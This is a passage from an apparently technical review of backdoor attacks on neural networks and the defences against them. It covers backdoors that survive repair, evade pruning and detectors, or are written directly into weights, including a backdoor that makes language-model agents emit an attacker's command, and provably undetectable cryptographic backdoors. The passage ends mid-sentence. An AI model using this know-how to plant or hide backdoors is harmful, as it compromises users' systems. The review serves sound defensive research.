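A repaired model may classify images with the original trigger correctly and still fail when the trigger is slightly altered. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for a single pattern to add to triggered images, changing no pixel by more than 12.75 grey levels. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM had cut WaNet's attack success rate to 1.0%. Adding such a pattern raised it to 95.0% when the attacker could read the repaired model's weights, and to 78.7% when the attacker could only query the model. After FST, the rate rose from 0.3% to 97.6% with access to the weights and to 82.2% with queries alone.

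They conclude that the original backdoor lies dormant in the repaired model, and measure how much of it remains with a backdoor existence coefficient:

$$\rho = \frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

$A$ is the backdoored model, $D$ the repaired one and $C$ a clean one. $S^{(l)}$ measures how similarly two models' backdoor-related neurons in layer $l$ respond to triggered images. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. FST scored high, plausibly because it starts by replacing the output layer and may leave much of the trigger detector in earlier layers intact.

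An extra pattern of this size could also be a universal adversarial perturbation that would fool any model. To check, Zhu and colleagues tried the same attack on clean models. The table gives the attack's success on clean models first and on repaired models second.

| Network and dataset | Weights known | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% / 93.9% | 57.0% / 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% / 67.1% | 50.9% / 61.8% |
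| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% / 85.2% | 43.6% / 51.0% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% / 71.0% | 14.0% / 40.8% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, where the WaNet results were striking, most of the effect appears even without a backdoor. Only the Tiny ImageNet results are strong evidence that part of the original backdoor remained. The paper also reports that patterns computed on some repaired models transfer to others. But for every attack, its figures for transfer to FT-SAM are identical to those for I-BAU with known weights, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

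In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained repaired models for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. Models repaired with ANP regained about 82% attack success on average, and those repaired with FST about 85%. Clean models given the same training did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept something that made it easy to relearn. An attacker usually can't retrain a victim's model, but an owner who later fine-tunes it on untrusted data might restore the backdoor by accident.

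Min and colleagues also built an attack that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains a generator to add noise of up to 16 grey levels, so that the repaired model's outputs match those of the retrained one. The first version also fooled clean models, as adversarial noise would, so they added a penalty for fooling a model whose backdoor they had thoroughly removed. With this penalty, the noise raised the attack's success rate on triggered images by an average of 66 percentage points in repaired models, but had little effect on clean models or on images without the trigger. This is hard to explain unless the repaired models still respond to the original trigger. Noise computed for one repair and used against others had an average success rate of 32%.

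One repair held up under retraining. If the defender fine-tuned on real triggered images with their correct labels, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 1.3% before retraining and 2.2% after it. To see why, Min and colleagues blended the weights of the backdoored model $W_0$ and a repaired model $W_1$:

$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

For the usual repairs, attack success rose by more than 20 points once the backdoored model supplied more than half of the mix. For the repair that used real triggers, attack success stayed low until the backdoored model supplied over 80% of the mix. The usual repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger no longer works, while the model's weights are still close to weights that would make it work again.

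Defenders rarely have the real trigger, so Min and colleagues' repair method, path-aware minimization (PAM), uses triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF. At each step, PAM computes the gradient at a point between the current weights and the backdoored weights, then applies it to the current weights. This keeps pushing the model away from the backdoored weights after the attack has stopped working.

On CIFAR-10, PAM reduced attack success to 2.2%, and retraining raised it to only 4.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, retraining raised attack success from 1.6% to 7.5%, and PAM reduced clean accuracy by almost five points. PAM depends on how well BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger, and BTI-DBF has failed on some patterns that cover the whole image. Min and colleagues tested PAM on BadNets, a blended pattern, the encoder noise and a clean-label attack, but not on WaNet or LIRA.

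## Backdoors built to leave little trace in the weights

Pruning removes a backdoor when a small set of neurons carries the trigger's signal. Xu and colleagues tested how common such neurons are by running 12 attacks against 17 defences, nine of which repair the weights. On CIFAR-10, every attack failed against at least one of those nine, including attacks built to hide in the input or in latent space. Some newer attacks therefore try to avoid creating neurons that pruning can target. Others put the whole backdoor in a handful of neurons so that very few weights change. These attacks succeed if nobody inspects those weights.

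### Measuring backdoor neurons

Xu and colleagues measure a channel's role in the backdoor by its trigger-activated change (TAC), the average difference between its output on a clean image and on the triggered copy:

$$\text{TAC}_l^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|f_l^{(k)}(x)-f_l^{(k)}(T(x))\big\|_2$$

Here $f_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the output of channel $k$ in layer $l$, and $D$ is a small set of clean images. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, each channel outputs a 4×4 grid of numbers. If the trigger raises all 16 numbers by 2, the channel's TAC is $\sqrt{16 \times 4} = 8$.

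Some of the 512 channels in that layer had much higher values in backdoored models than any channel had in a clean one. Xu and colleagues then set every channel above a threshold to zero. For each of the ten attacks they tried this on, some threshold removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. So a separable set of channels does carry these backdoors, but a defender would still have to find those channels without having the trigger.

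### Which attacks fell to which repairs

The next table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for 10 of the 12 attacks and for Grond, which Xu and colleagues developed. Xu and colleagues count an attack as surviving a repair if its success rate stays above 60%. AdvDoor uses adversarial noise as its trigger. Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose trigger imitates features of the target class. SSDT's triggers differ between images and work only on images from chosen source classes.

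| Attack | Before repair | Average after 4 pruning methods | Average after 5 fine-tuning methods | Lowest after any repair | Repairs survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% | 1.1% | 2 of 9 |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% | 0.3% | 4 of 9 |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0 of 9 |
| Input-aware trigger | 97.1% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0 of 9 |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 1.0% | 0 of 9 |
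| SSDT | 90.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0 of 9 |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% | 1.2% | 4 of 9 |
| AdvDoor | 100% | 44.6% | 57.4% | 1.2% | 4 of 9 |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% | 24.0% | 5 of 9 |
| DFBA | 100% | 5.0% | 54.6% | 0.0% | 2 of 9 |
| Grond (5% poisoning) | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 9 of 9 |

An attack's failure against one of nine repairs is weak evidence that a defender could stop it, because the defender doesn't know which attack they face and so can't pick the repair that works. But FT-SAM alone, which fine-tunes at weights where the clean loss is higher, cut the success rate of all 12 attacks to 24% or less on CIFAR-10, so a defender who always used it would have done well there.

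The finding is weaker on larger images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, attack success rates after FT-SAM were still 98.9% for AdvDoor, 83.4% for Narcissus and 76.0% for SSDT, and AdvDoor stayed above 60% under all three repairs tested. Xu and colleagues had shortened FT-SAM to 25 epochs on this dataset because its default settings cut clean accuracy to 46.5%. They consider the change harmless, since FT-SAM usually converges within 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, but a repair may need longer on a harder dataset. Zhu and colleagues re-activated backdoors in repaired models, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

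### Grond: training against the repair

Grond is a supply-chain attack with two parts, a faint trigger and an extra step in training. The trigger is a single noise pattern $\delta$ that changes no pixel by more than 8 grey levels. The attacker computes it on a separate clean model $f_{\text{clean}}$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

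The pattern is a universal adversarial perturbation that pushes images of every class towards the target class $t$. The attacker adds it to some training images of the target class without changing their labels. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 5% means altering half of the target class's training images.

The pattern already resembles features of the target class, so the network needs little change to respond to it. With the same training, the computed pattern succeeded 98.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% for random noise of the same size.

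Xu and colleagues call the extra training step adversarial backdoor injection. After every epoch, it computes for each channel an upper bound $\sigma$ on how much the channel can amplify a change in its input. A channel that detects a faint trigger has to amplify small changes, so it tends to have a high bound. The step overwrites the weights $\theta^{(k)}$ of any channel that stands out in its layer with the layer's average weights:

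$$\theta^{(k)} \leftarrow \text{mean}(\theta) \quad \text{if} \quad \sigma(\theta^{(k)}) > \text{mean}(\sigma) + 3\,\text{std}(\sigma)$$

If the bounds followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% of channels would exceed the threshold by chance, or fewer than one in a layer of 512. Ordinary channels therefore usually keep their weights, while a channel that becomes a strong trigger detector loses them at the end of the epoch. Over 200 epochs, the network can keep the backdoor only by spreading it over many channels. When Xu and colleagues used the real trigger to prune a Grond model by TAC, clean accuracy fell too.

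CLP, one of the four pruning methods, uses the same bound to choose which channels to remove. Grond therefore trains directly against CLP, so its 87.9% success after CLP is unsurprising. Its survival against the other eight repairs is better evidence that the backdoor is hard to isolate. The step also helped BadNets, the blended pattern and Adap-Blend resist ANP, but it did little for WaNet, BppAttack and the input-aware trigger. Xu and colleagues conjecture that this is because faint triggers depend on prominent internal features.

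Grond's trigger is adversarial noise, so it might fool a repaired network even without the planted backdoor. Comparing Grond with AdvDoor partly tests this, because Xu and colleagues gave both attacks the same pattern and target class. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut AdvDoor's success rate to 1.2%, so the pattern alone hardly fools that repaired network, and Grond's 80.1% must come mostly from what training planted. On the ImageNet subset, AdvDoor kept 98.9% after FT-SAM and Grond kept 95.1%. Grond's extra step made no visible difference against FT-SAM there, and the trigger may work partly as an ordinary adversarial example.

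Detectors that search for a trigger also did badly. Xu and colleagues trained 20 Grond models at each of three poisoning rates. Neural Cleanse flagged 8 of the 60 models and BTI-DBF flagged 11. FeatureRE, which had caught most WaNet models, flagged none, probably because Grond mixes the trigger's activations with ordinary ones.

### What still reduces Grond

Grond's results vary more on other network designs. The next table gives its success rate on CIFAR-10 after three repairs, for each network the attacker used to compute the trigger.

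| Victim network | Trigger computed on | FT-SAM | I-BAU | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet-18 | 78.4% | 14.5% | 92.7% |
| VGG16 | VGG16 | 95.1% | 76.5% | 90.6% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet-18 | 23.9% | 48.1% | 88.9% |
| DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 | 16.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-18 | 2.2% | 91.7% | 3.8% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 90.1% | 97.2% | 97.3% |

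Using the victim's own architecture helped the attack a great deal on InceptionNeXt, and a supply-chain attacker can always do this because they deliver the network. On DenseNet it didn't help against FT-SAM. Grond does bypass most defences whatever the architecture, as Xu and colleagues write, but a defender using FT-SAM on a DenseNet could have removed most of the backdoor.

Confusion training, a defence that inspects the training set, found nearly all of Grond's poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 5% but missed most of them at 2.5%. The defender trains a model on the suspect data mixed with randomly labelled clean images. The random labels keep the model from learning to match objects to classes, but it still learns to match the trigger to the target class, so images that it still assigns to their given label are suspect. At 5%, this found 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images, with 671 false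 alarms among 47,500 clean ones. At 2.5%, it found 115 of 1,250 and raised 7,220 false alarms.

The attacker can poison less of the training data, since Grond still succeeded 95.8% of the time at the lower poisoning rate. Confusion training also requires the model's training data, but the victim of a supply-chain attack normally receives only the weights.

### Placing triggered inputs where clean data are rare

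Grond spreads the backdoor over neurons that the network also uses for clean images. *DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) instead proposes making the backdoor depend on inputs unlike any of the clean images used for fine-tuning, so that it might survive this repair. Its density-aware attack poisons the training data with a sample-specific trigger of at most 4 grey levels.

They start from an idealised victim whose classifier learns the true class probabilities of the poisoned data. Let $p(x)$ be the density of clean images at $x$, $q(x)$ the density of triggered ones, $\rho$ the poisoning rate, and $c(x)$ the probability that a clean classifier gives the target class. The poisoned classifier then gives the target class the probability

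$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,c(x) + \rho\, q(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\, q(x)}$$

Suppose the poisoning rate is 1% and a clean classifier would never put the image $x$ in the target class, so $c(x) = 0$. If clean and triggered images are equally common at $x$, the target class has a probability of 1%. That probability exceeds 50% only if triggered images are more than 99 times as common at $x$ as clean ones, and it reaches 91% when they are 1,000 times as common.

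The attack therefore succeeds most reliably when triggered images lie where clean images are rare. This placement also protects clean accuracy, because few triggered images then fall among the clean ones, and they barely change the probabilities there. Stealthy attacks usually trade attack success against clean accuracy, but in this model the same placement helps both.

The attacker turns the condition into a trigger with a two-level optimisation. The outer level adjusts a generator that adds noise to each image, so as to minimise a weighted sum of the extra target-class probability on clean images and the failure rate on triggered ones. Both quantities depend on the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, which is unknown and changes whenever the generator does. The inner level therefore trains a second network to estimate the ratio for the current triggers. The optimisation runs for 150 rounds, each with 400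 inner steps and 30 outer steps. The attacker then uses the trained generator to poison a dataset.

The formula alone can't explain why the attack is durable. A yellow square satisfies its condition almost perfectly, since hardly any clean image contains one, yet fine-tuning often removes a BadNets backdoor. Wang and colleagues argue that triggered images have to fall in a low-density part of the model's latent space, where clean examples provide little signal for repairing the model. But their procedure estimates densities over images, so it controls latent placement only indirectly. Min and colleagues' linear-probing results are also evidence against the argument, because retraining the output layer removed backdoors most easily when triggered images formed a separate latent group.

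### How well it survives

Wang and colleagues tested feature shift tuning (FST), which replaces the output layer and moves the latent representations. The table gives success rates after FST at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. The last column gives the best result among six rival attacks: BadNets, the blended pattern, Adap-Blend, BppAttack, the encoder noise and WaveAttack, which hides its trigger in fine image detail.

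| Dataset | Density-aware attack | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% / 96.7% / 100% | 1.5% / 0.2% / 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% / 79.4% / 60.2% | 13.8% / 8.6% / 5.2% |
| Traffic signs | 52.2% / 40.2% / 71.3% | 0.6% / 0.4% / 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.8% / 43.3% / 31.5% | 6.8% / 3.1% / 1.3% |

The rival results are all in single digits except WaveAttack's on CIFAR-10, where the repair also cut clean accuracy from 89% to 74%. According to the abstract, the lead under fine-tuning is 50 to 85 percentage points, but under FST it ranges from 30 points on Tiny ImageNet to almost 100 on digit images. Under another fine-tuning method, the older encoder-noise attack did better on traffic signs at 5% poisoning, with 90.1% against 74.8%.

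RNP found almost no neurons to remove in the CIFAR-10 model, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Fine-pruning reduced the attack's success rate only after removing nearly all 512 filters, and by then clean accuracy had collapsed too.

It's unclear which repair the backdoor survived in the FST test, because *DSA* describes FST in two ways and neither matches the method that Min and colleagues published. The main text describes a sharpness-aware objective, and the appendix describes updating selected weights according to Fisher information. Wang and colleagues also didn't test FT-SAM, the strongest repair in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

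The backdoor may also survive partly because its trigger acts as adversarial noise. The objective includes a small term favouring triggers that make a clean classifier predict the target class. Wang and colleagues' comparisons don't include a clean model, so they can't separate this effect from that of the backdoor itself. Triggers designed with a stronger clean classifier lasted better. On CIFAR-10, attack success after the FST defence was 87.1% with the largest of five classifiers and 43.9% with the smallest. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak classifier ties the backdoor to a limited set of features. But noise computed on a better classifier should also fool other clean models more often, which would produce the same pattern.

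### Does rarity make the inputs easier to detect?

An attack that moves its inputs away from clean data should be vulnerable to a defender who looks for unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, STRIP, heat maps and SampDetox, a method that disturbs and cleans suspect images. The first three failed, but none of those three measures how rare an input is.

SampDetox cut the attack's success rate to 17.0% and left clean accuracy at 90.3%. Wang and colleagues stress that this was the highest remaining success rate among the seven attacks, with WaveAttack next at 7.6%. Even so, a defence that acts on the images removed most of the effect of a backdoor that had survived repairs to the weights.

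More direct tests are available. The frequency detector that Zeng, Park and colleagues trained in 2021 in effect tests for one kind of rarity, because natural photographs seldom contain much fine detail. Because the attack poisons the training data, the defender also has the training set and can run SPECTRE on the latent representations. SPECTRE should find the triggered images if they lie far from clean ones in latent space, and a failure to find them would cast doubt on the proposed explanation for the attack's durability. However, low density is hard to estimate for images with thousands of pixel values, and a general-purpose detector might miss noise of 4 grey levels.

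### Writing a backdoor straight into the weights

An attacker with access to the weights may not need to train on triggered images. Xu and colleagues describe how such attacks developed. Early attacks flipped chosen bits of a model in computer memory. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin's handcrafted backdoors (2022) changed selected weights by hand to raise the target class's score, but the attacker needed some clean data to choose the weights. A 2023 attack replaced that data with unrelated images. DFBA (2024) needs neither data nor retraining, because it builds a path of one neuron per layer from the trigger to the target class.

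DFBA changes very few weights but still leaves a trace, because a channel that only detects the trigger is easy to isolate. Fine-pruning cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.03%, and the other three pruning methods cut it to below 10%. The attack did better against some fine-tuning methods, and still succeeded 100% of the time after I-BAU.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) extended such edits to AI agents, language models that run commands on a computer. Its method, Lazarus, repurposes neurons in the last feed-forward block that contribute almost nothing to ordinary text. After the edit, a chosen string in the agent's context makes the model output a short, preset command. That command can download and run a larger program, which can give the attacker all of the agent's permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, found the core idea by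 itself in February 2026.

In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the edit changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the block. After these were fitted on 23 example sessions, the model predicted the full command in 98.8% of triggered test sessions. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, an edit to six neurons reached 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. These figures come from recorded sessions in which the model was given the earlier words of the command at each step. The attack was less reliable across agent programs, each of which expects commands in its own format. One shared edit succeeded 26% and 75% of the time with two programs it had been fitted to, and 40% with a third.

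Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the edit. Nemotron never produced the command in 2,169 sessions without the trigger, which puts the rate of accidental activation below about 0.14% with 95% confidence. The edited Qwen models completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. With one attempt per task, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do all the editing. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to plant backdoors, without any training, in vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The agents also designed the triggers, which could change each pixel by at most 4 grey levels. In models that screen images for harmful content, the trigger made the model rate unsafe images as safe 93–100% of the time. In models that read text from images, it made the model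 output the attacker's text 78–100% of the time.

Accuracy on clean images barely changed, and the smallest edit altered 0.0003% of the weights, which would be 12,000 weights in a model with 4 billion. Each attack cost less than $30 in agent fees. The agent's own safety filter stopped one of the six attempts on content-screening models. These results suggest that expertise and computing power no longer do much to limit who can write a backdoor directly into a large model.

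### Inspecting a downloaded model

Both kinds of edit leave evidence in the weights, but inspectors detect one much more reliably than the other. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with two hours to examine each and no original for comparison. The set contained 114 edited models and 103 clean ones.

| Inspector | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged |
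|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% |

GPT-6 Astra made no decision on the remaining edited models or on nearly all the clean ones, so it could flag a model as edited but could almost never confirm that one was clean. Opus 5.5 correctly identified 93% of the clean models, but it also called 47 edited ones clean. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents, which overstates their ability when they have nothing to compare the model with.

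Dabholkar and colleagues report that an agent examining model weights flagged every backdoored model and flagged no clean ones. Their attacks covered only five base models, so this is much weaker evidence of a low miss rate than the Lazarus test, which used 114 edited models, although those were variants of just three base models.

Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that looks for neurons whose weight vectors are unusually long or short compared with others in the last feed-forward block. It flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. If one downloaded model in a thousand carried such an edit, the detector would raise about 106 false alarms for each edited model it caught. It also depends on where and how Lazarus makes its edits, so an attacker who knew the test could use another layer or try to keep the lengths ordinary, much as Grond does with CLP's bound. For some specially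 constructed networks, there are cryptographic arguments that no efficient inspection would succeed.

Scanners that rely on traces of poisoned training may be less effective when someone has edited the model directly. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for backdoors in language models that works partly by getting a model to repeat poisoned examples it memorised in training. A directly edited model may have no such examples to repeat, but the scanner also uses unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention, which might still appear.

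Pruning is an obvious countermeasure to try because Lazarus uses the dormant neurons that fine-pruning removes first. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this but do not determine whether a given pruning rule would remove the command.

The most reliable check is to compare the model with the original it was supposedly derived from. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas these edits change a few weight vectors a lot. The comparison needs a trustworthy original, so it can't help if an insider edited the weights before the developer first released them. In a Microsoft blog post quoted by Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, explains that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe. Microsoft had not seen attackers use this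 backdoor technique.

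## Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

Papailiopoulos's warning that no scan can prove a model safe came from experience with one kind of edit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some networks can be given backdoors that no efficient test can find, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. The proofs cover networks with an extra component that anyone reading the weights could spot, and very simple networks whose hidden weights are random. In 2026 two teams tried to extend the idea to ordinary trained image classifiers, but one proved a theorem from which little can be concluded about the models it tested, and the other offered a conjecture without a proof.

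### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues compare two ways of producing a binary classifier. An honest trainer runs a standard procedure and gets a model $h$. The attacker runs a different procedure and gets a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that $\tilde h$ puts in the other class.

A distinguisher $A$ is any program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. Its advantage is

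$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big|$$

A distinguisher that flags 30% of backdoored models and 30% of honestly trained ones has an advantage of zero. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. A distinguisher is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in a security parameter $n$, roughly the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$.

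In the black-box version of the definition, the distinguisher can only query the model and see its outputs, while in the white-box version it also sees every weight. Under both versions, the backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise the distinguisher could efficiently tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Neither version requires the trigger to fail on an honest model, so a backdoor can meet the definition even if its trigger also works as an ordinary adversarial example.

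### A hidden signature check

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Whoever holds the secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Producing a valid signature without the signing key is infeasible.

The attacker takes any model $h$ and treats its input as three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$ and a block of bits $\sigma$. The backdoored model is

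$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values. A 2,048-bit signature would fit into the lowest bits of 2,048 of them, $y$ would take the lowest bit of one more, and the remaining bits of the image would serve as $w$. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker chooses the answer $y$, signs $(w,y)$ and writes $y$ and the signature into the image. No value changes by more than one grey level, so the change is about as faint as LIRA's noise.

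The two models give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so anyone who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature. Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version that uses a secret checksum instead of the signature. An observer who saw enough triggered inputs for that version could work out the checksum.

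The signature check is part of the network, so someone reading the weights could find it. With one suitable signature scheme, the check needs only four layers, which run alongside the original ones. Someone who found it still couldn't trigger the backdoor, but could presumably remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that the gradient of every loss function is zero at its weights and fine-tuning by gradient descent changes nothing. A defender would probably notice this, since training on new data normally changes a network.

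Obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its workings are unreadable, is a natural way to hide the check. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the standard guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation, is too weak by itself because it covers only pairs of programs that agree on every input, and the clean and backdoored models disagree on signed inputs.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses obfuscation to achieve white-box undetectability. The method converts a network into a Boolean circuit, embeds the backdoor with cryptographic tools and converts the result back into a network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as mainly theoretical, with no demonstration on a realistic network. *Undetectable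 Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of obfuscation still impractical.

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. No efficient adversary can activate the backdoor without knowing the trigger, even with access to the weights. However, Eggen and colleagues note that this falls short of full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might still learn that a backdoor is there.

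### A random network with a secret direction

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. It averages the neurons' outputs and compares the average with a threshold $\tau$:

$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \text{ReLU}(g_i\cdot x) - \tau\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws each weight vector $g_i$ from the normal distribution $N(0, I)$, which has variance 1 in every direction, and uses the data only to set $\tau$. The attacker picks a secret vector $\nu$ of length 1 with only $k$ nonzero entries, and draws the weights from

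$$g_i \sim N(0,\; I + \theta\,\nu\nu^{\top})$$

The variance is now $1+\theta$ along $\nu$ and still 1 in every perpendicular direction. The attacker triggers the backdoor by replacing $x$ with $x + \lambda\nu$.

For any fixed input, $g_i \cdot x$ has variance

$$\|x\|^2 + \theta\,(\nu\cdot x)^2$$

and the average output of the neurons is about 0.4 times the square root of this.

Suppose $x$ has 10,000 values, each 0.01 or −0.01, so its length is 1. Let $\nu$ have 100 nonzero entries of 0.1 each, and let $\theta = 1$. Then $\nu\cdot x$ is a sum of 100 terms, each 0.001 or −0.001, and is typically about 0.01 in size. The secret direction therefore raises the variance only from 1 to 1.0001. Adding $2\nu$ to $x$ makes $\nu\cdot x$ about 2 and the squared length about 5, so the variance becomes about $5 + 4 = 9$.

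| Input | Average output, honest network | Average output, backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| $x + 2\nu$ | 0.89 | 1.20 |

The honest network's output also more than doubles, because the triggered input is longer. The secret direction determines the answer only if $\tau$ lies between 0.89 and 1.20. But a threshold that separates ordinary inputs of length 1 has to be near 0.40, where the same trigger would also flip an honest network's answer. Nor is the trigger subtle, since it changes 100 of the values by 0.2, twenty times their normal size. Goldwasser and colleagues present this construction for its intuition and say they did not try to optimise it.

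Another of their constructions, based on a method called random Fourier features, doesn't have this problem. Its hidden neurons compute cosines, and adding the key to an input flips the sign of every neuron's output, which flips the answer. In a network without the backdoor, the same key would shift the neurons by unrelated amounts. The proof that the backdoor is hard to detect assumes that lattice problems are hard to solve, as does encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

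### Why the secret direction is hard to find

Anyone who knows $\nu$ can expose the backdoor in the random ReLU network by measuring the variance of the weights along $\nu$, which is 2 in the example instead of 1. Without $\nu$, the defender must decide whether the $m$ weight vectors came from $N(0,I)$ or from $N(0, I+\theta\nu\nu^\top)$ for some unknown sparse $\nu$. This is the detection version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which looks for sparse directions in which data vary most.

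The obvious methods fail in the example. A defender could measure the variance of the weights on each input value separately. For the 100 values that $\nu$ uses, the variance is 1.01 instead of 1, but an estimate from 10,000 neurons has a standard error of 0.014, which is larger than the difference. The defender could also look for the direction with the largest variance. With as many neurons as inputs, however, random noise alone produces directions with a measured variance of up to about 4, so $\nu$'s variance of 2 doesn't stand out. Checking every possible set of 100 input values would work, but there are more than $10^{241}$ sets.

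The hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing when $\theta$ is small enough. It follows from the planted clique conjecture, which is about random graphs on $n$ nodes where each pair is linked with probability $1/2$. The conjecture is that if $k$ is well below $\sqrt n$, no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has also chosen $k$ of the nodes and linked them all to each other.

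Under this assumption, defences that inspect latent representations, such as spectral signatures, also fail. They are efficient algorithms, so they can't detect the backdoor without also solving a problem that researchers consider infeasible.

### What the proof does not cover

The hidden weights in these networks are set at random and never trained. In practice, gradient descent changes every weight, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that, and whether one could also be non-replicable. Their backdoor is easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its triggered version gives $\lambda\nu$. A defender who obtained one such pair could trigger the backdoor at will and would also know where in the weights to look for it.

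A customer can block the attack by supplying the random numbers for training and requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. This works when the customer is only renting computing power, but not when the trainer also chooses the method. The guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable is asymptotic. For the sparse PCA version, the advantage of any efficient test over random guessing goes to zero as the network grows, but more slowly than cryptographers usually require. The proof doesn't include a figure for a network of a particular size.

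### Adding noise to a trained classifier

The weights of a trained network don't follow a known distribution, so there is no obvious honest counterpart to $N(0,I)$. Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding noise. They take a finished classifier and edit only its last, fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. In a ResNet-18 this is just the output layer. An edited neuron with original weights $w$ gets the weights

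$$\tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\tau$ in every direction, $s$ is a secret direction that is sparse in a suitable coordinate system, and $\xi$ is a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the output layer, the target class gets the largest $\xi$. The trigger is a single pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 grey levels and pushes the latent representation of any image along $s$.

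The proof compares the backdoored model with a reference model whose weights are $w + \eta$. Subtracting $w$ and dividing by $\tau$ turns the reference weights into samples from $N(0,I)$ and the backdoored weights into samples from $N(0, I+\theta ss^\top)$, with $\theta = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. Anyone who could tell the two models apart could therefore solve sparse PCA.

They also tested each trigger on the clean model, a control that the LIRA paper lacks. The table shows averages over ten runs. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

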